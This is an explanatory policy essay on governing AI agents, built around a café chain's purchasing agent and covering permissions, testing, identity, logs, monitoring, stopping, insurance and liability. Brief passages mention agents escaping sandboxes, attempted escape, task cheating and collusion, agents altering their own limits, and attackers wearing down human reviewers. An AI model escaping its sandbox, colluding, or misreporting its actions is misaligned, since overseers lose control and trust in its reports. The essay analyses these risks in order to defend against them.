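An administrator usually sets an ordinary program's permissions once. An agent's task may change several times an hour, so the companion report recommends that its permissions change with the task. While comparing prices, the cafés' purchasing agent could read wholesalers' websites but not spend money. When it was ready to order, other software would let it pay a set amount to one wholesaler, then withdraw that permission. Bain & Company's *Agentic AI Governance* recommends that the platform also cap spending, running time and the number of tools an agent can use in a row, rather than leave these limits to the agent's judgement.

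Some products already work this way. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has no network access by default and can edit files only in its own workspace. Anthropic's Claude Code can restrict both file and network access, because an agent can use either one to escape if it is left unrestricted. Such isolation can fail, as it did before the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

Agents have to be tested where they will be used, because a model's developer cannot know what is in a café's inbox. The companion report has the builder create realistic tests and the deployer decide what result is good enough. The café chain could give the agent real invoices and an empty account for a month, then compare its orders with the manager's.

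A month of tests would still miss rare errors. If the agent makes a mistaken payment in 1% of orders, the chance that it gets through 300 test orders without one is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

A test with no errors would therefore be good evidence against an error rate above 1%, but it could not rule out one mistake in a thousand orders. A small firm can't afford tens of thousands of trials for each customer, and it would have to repeat some of them whenever it changed the model or added a tool. Shared tools reduce the cost. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one AI system to test another in realistic situations and scores the results. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in its own testing.

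### Identity and the privacy objection

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identity system that 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry discussed at a workshop in August. The café chain would register its agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that does not reveal the chain's name. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its model, builder, test results and what it is authorized to do.

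A wholesaler could then decide how much to check. For a $60 milk order, it might ignore the identifier or only confirm that it exists. For a $20,000 order, it could ask the registry whether the agent was authorized to spend that much. If the agent caused harm, the wholesaler could use legal process to learn who was behind it.

A registry could build up a record of whom each person's agent deals with, and people might have to keep proving that they are not agents. Hadfield and colleagues accept both concerns, and propose collecting little data and leaving the sensitive part with a neutral third party. That would protect the chain from a curious wholesaler, but would do less against a hacker who broke into the registry or a government with broad powers to demand its data. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper on identifiers, monitoring and logs, also considers how such measures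 could concentrate power. It warns that knowing what agents do does not by itself give the people they harm any power to intervene.

Parts of this system exist. ChatGPT's agent cryptographically signs its requests to websites, and the internet company Cloudflare helps sites check such signatures. A valid signature shows the wholesaler that the request came from that agent, but not that the café chain authorised the order. Nobody has settled who should write the common rules. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that digital credentials for people still work poorly across borders. It also reports that the UN General Assembly will consider the question of agents on 15 December.

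### Logs that expose what they record

A useful log records what the agent read, which tools it used, what it asked them to do and what happened. It should also reveal tampering. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\ \text{entry}_t)$$

If someone changes a payment amount in entry 40, the fingerprints from entry 40 onwards no longer match. But the builder could recalculate them all, so the method protects the café chain only if someone else has a recent copy.

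A log this detailed would also contain the employee's sick note that the agent found in the inbox. Google's security guidance, which the companion report cites, warns that logs can become targets for attackers. The builder could store sensitive documents separately, restrict who can open them and delete them sooner than the record of the agent's actions. But if it deletes an invoice too soon, nobody will be able to tell whether the agent misread it. Deleting these documents shortly after the deadline for disputing a payment would be a reasonable compromise.

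### Monitoring, stopping and approval

Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents, because they are fast and opaque. Software can monitor agents at that speed. According to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, a Brookings Institution article by Signé and Yee Amezaga, favours checks at several points while an agent is working, with a way to pass problems to a person and a remedy for those affected. The commentary adds that monitoring software mostly catches what its designers anticipated, and itself needs supervision.

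The companion report recommends that monitoring never rely on the agent's own account of its actions. It also recommends a stop control that the agent cannot access, with milder steps before a full shutdown. At the cafés, software might slow the agent down after five orders in an hour, block its payments if a supplier's bank details change, and shut it off if it tries to alter its own limits.

A model provider can also stop an agent by cutting off the model, but this affects everyone who uses that model, so one misbehaving purchasing agent would rarely justify it. In June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days.

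Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes rollbacks, which would void or reverse an agent's actions. A payment service could support this by holding an agent's larger payments for an hour. If an action cannot be reversed, a person should approve it first. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before consequential actions, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

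People stop reading approval requests if they see too many. Anthropic and Perplexity raised this problem in their responses to NIST, and Microsoft argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. The manager should therefore see the payee, the amount and the original invoice, not the agent's description of them.

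In Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to supervising the whole task, which could work well for drafting or coding. However, the data does not show that they caught the serious errors, and an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

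### Reporting, registration and insurance

Several other proposals include incident reporting, registration and insurance, which are not among the ten principles. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop held with Brookings, calls for ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* would let anyone affected, including other agents, report an incident. This matters because a wholesaler may notice strange orders before the café chain does.

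Hadfield and colleagues also want AI developers to publish regular "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter. For agents that the developer uses internally, the cards would give figures on problems such as attempts to escape, cheating on tasks and attempted collusion. For customers' use, they would cover topics such as misuse and the model's reliability. Developers already have most of this data, so the cost should be modest. But a developer often cannot see what happened in a customer's payment account, so its card would leave out many of the losses that matter to businesses.

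Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* compares agent registries with the system that tracks ships and their owners. The comparison works better for ownership than for tracking, because a ship lasts for decades and is hard to hide, while software can copy an agent a thousand times in a minute. Hadfield and colleagues say a registry would have to handle both agents that last 20 milliseconds and agents that last 20 years. China plans a registration platform and has begun work on national standards for agents' identity codes.

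Insurance would pay victims even when a small builder could not, and an insurer could charge less for an agent with a spending limit. The companion report says methods for pricing agents' failures are at an early stage. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 purchasing agents, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a $20,000 loss. The expected cost is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.005 \times \$20{,}000 = \$100{,}000,$$

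or $100 per agent. If the agents fail independently, the insurer can expect about five claims a year. If they all run on one model and share a flaw, it might have no claims for many years and then 1,000 at once, for $20 million. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital, and small firms would pay for it in their premiums.

A few politicians would let agents carry duties themselves. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a type of company that people own and agents run, and Delaware has a similar proposal. Hadfield and colleagues doubt that this is necessary, and warn that owners could use it to shift liability onto the agent. The right to sue an agent is of little use if the agent has no money, so such a law would at least need to require assets or insurance.

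### How the duties could divide

CeRAI's *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no settled way to allocate liability among the companies behind an agent. The companion report assigns practical tasks more definitely, mainly to agent builders, deployers and cloud platforms. It gives model developers tasks under only two of its ten principles, traceable identity and adversarial resilience, and has no separate list of tasks for users or for the sites where agents act. The table's entries for builders and deployers mostly follow the companion report. Most entries for model providers, all entries for users and site operators, and the last two rows are inferences from what each party can see and control.

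| Duty | Model provider | Agent builder | Deployer | User | Site or service operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Explains the model's known weaknesses | Makes access narrow and temporary | Chooses accounts and spending limits | Keeps personal passwords from the agent | Offers restricted access for agents |
| Traceable identity | Says when the model has changed | Builds the system of credentials | Names a person responsible for each agent | Lets the agent act under its own identity | Checks credentials when stakes are high |
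| Action log | Keeps records of requests to the model | Builds the log | Protects it and controls access | Checks the list of completed actions | Keeps its own transaction record |
| Testing | Tests the model against attacks | Tests the agent with its tools | Tries it on its own work | Reports errors during the trial | Offers a safe copy of the service |
| Monitoring | Looks for misuse across customers | Builds alerts separate from the agent | Sets the alerts and responds | Reports odd behaviour | Flags unusual requests |
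| Means to stop | Can cut off the model | Builds a control the agent can't reach | Decides when to use it | Can pause the agent | Can block the agent or hold a payment |
| Human approval | None | Shows the reviewer the original facts | Decides which actions need approval | Reads the request and decides | Confirms changes to payees |
| Incident reporting | Warns builders of faults in the model | Warns its other customers | Tells the people affected | Tells the deployer | Tells the deployer |
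| Registration or insurance | Supplies facts about the model | Insures against defects | Registers the agent and insures against harm to others | None | Can require either one |

The builder has the most duties, and in the café example the builder is a firm of ten people. Cloud platforms can take on some of these duties, since some already sell isolated environments and identity services that a small firm could not build. A law could also accept use of such a service as proof that the firm had met the duty. This would lower costs but leave small firms more dependent on a few large suppliers, and a flaw in one supplier's service would affect every firm that uses it.

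### After one mistaken payment

Suppose a wholesaler sends an invoice for $1,850, and the purchasing agent misreads it and pays $18,500. Five parties had some part in the payment.

| Party | What it holds | How it could have stopped the payment | Whom it should tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Perhaps the text it received and the model's answer | It could only have made the misreading less likely | Other builders, if the error is common |
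| Small firm that built the agent | The log of the agent's steps | A check of each invoice against the order | The chain, its other customers and the model provider |
| Café chain | Its emails, the agent's settings and past approvals | A rule that payments over $500 need approval | The small firm, the payment service and the wholesaler |
| Café manager | What the approval request showed, if there was one | Rejecting the request | The chain's head office |
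| Payment service | The amount, time and recipient | A spending limit or a delay on unusual payments | The chain |

The small firm holds the best evidence and may be at fault, so the chain should insist on its own copy of the log. The payment limit would have been the cheapest protection, and it works whatever caused the error. This is a good reason to make the chain responsible for setting the limit and to require the payment service to offer it. The model provider's duties matter more for errors that recur across many businesses.

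The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require anyone to report a loss this small to an authority. That is sensible for a single payment. But if 400 businesses lost money to the same misreading, each might treat it as a private dispute, and only the small firm or the model provider could notice the pattern. Requiring builders to report repeated faults would address this with less of a burden than requiring every café to report every mistake.

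### When no agent is at fault

Now suppose that a wholesaler's sales agent raises the price of milk by 5% whenever orders increase sharply. Two hundred cafés use purchasing agents that order early whenever the price goes up, to avoid paying more later. The early orders look like higher demand, so the sales agent raises the price again. After ten rounds the price is

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

times what it was. Every agent has stayed within its spending limit, every identity is genuine and every log is complete. No manager saw a payment large enough to need approval, and no company has an error to report.

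The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, told NIST that a scheme that certifies each agent separately would approve a system capable of this kind of harm. A café chain would notice that milk cost 63% more, but it could easily mistake the cause for a shortage.

Some companies already limit interactions among their own agents. Anthropic's service for running agents caps how many can work at once and how far one can delegate to another. But no company can impose such caps on a competitor's agents. Joint tests would help, but companies may be reluctant to expose their proprietary agents to one another, according to the companion report. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants environments for testing whether agents conflict or collude, and automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.

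If the cafés and the wholesaler trade on a marketplace, its operator sees all the orders and could pause trading when a price moves too far, as stock exchanges do, so the duty to watch the whole system would suit the operator best. Trades made directly over the internet have no operator, and none of the five parties in the payment example could take its place. The cafés would also struggle to sue anyone for negligence if each company had taken reasonable care. Insurance could still pay them, because it need not depend on fault, but an insurer would face many claims at once.

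### Agents that no rule reaches

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove many of its safeguards and build an agent without registering it. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. Once a developer has released the weights, it cannot recall them or cut off a user who causes harm.

*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests reaching these agents through the companies that supply their computing power, tools and services. A cloud company could ask for a customer's identity before renting out many chips, and a bank could refuse payments from an agent without a registered owner. Neither check would stop someone who ran a small model on a home computer and had the agent pose as a person.

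Hadfield and colleagues would also restrict agents' access to payment systems, but acknowledge that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where transactions are hard to reverse and often have no identity check. They suggest that developers train agents not to use cryptocurrencies unless a person tells them to. However, someone who controls an open model could undo that training. The duties on builders and deployers would achieve little against such an agent, and a wholesaler would have to rely on the checks it already uses against human fraudsters, such as waiting for a payment to clear before sending the goods.
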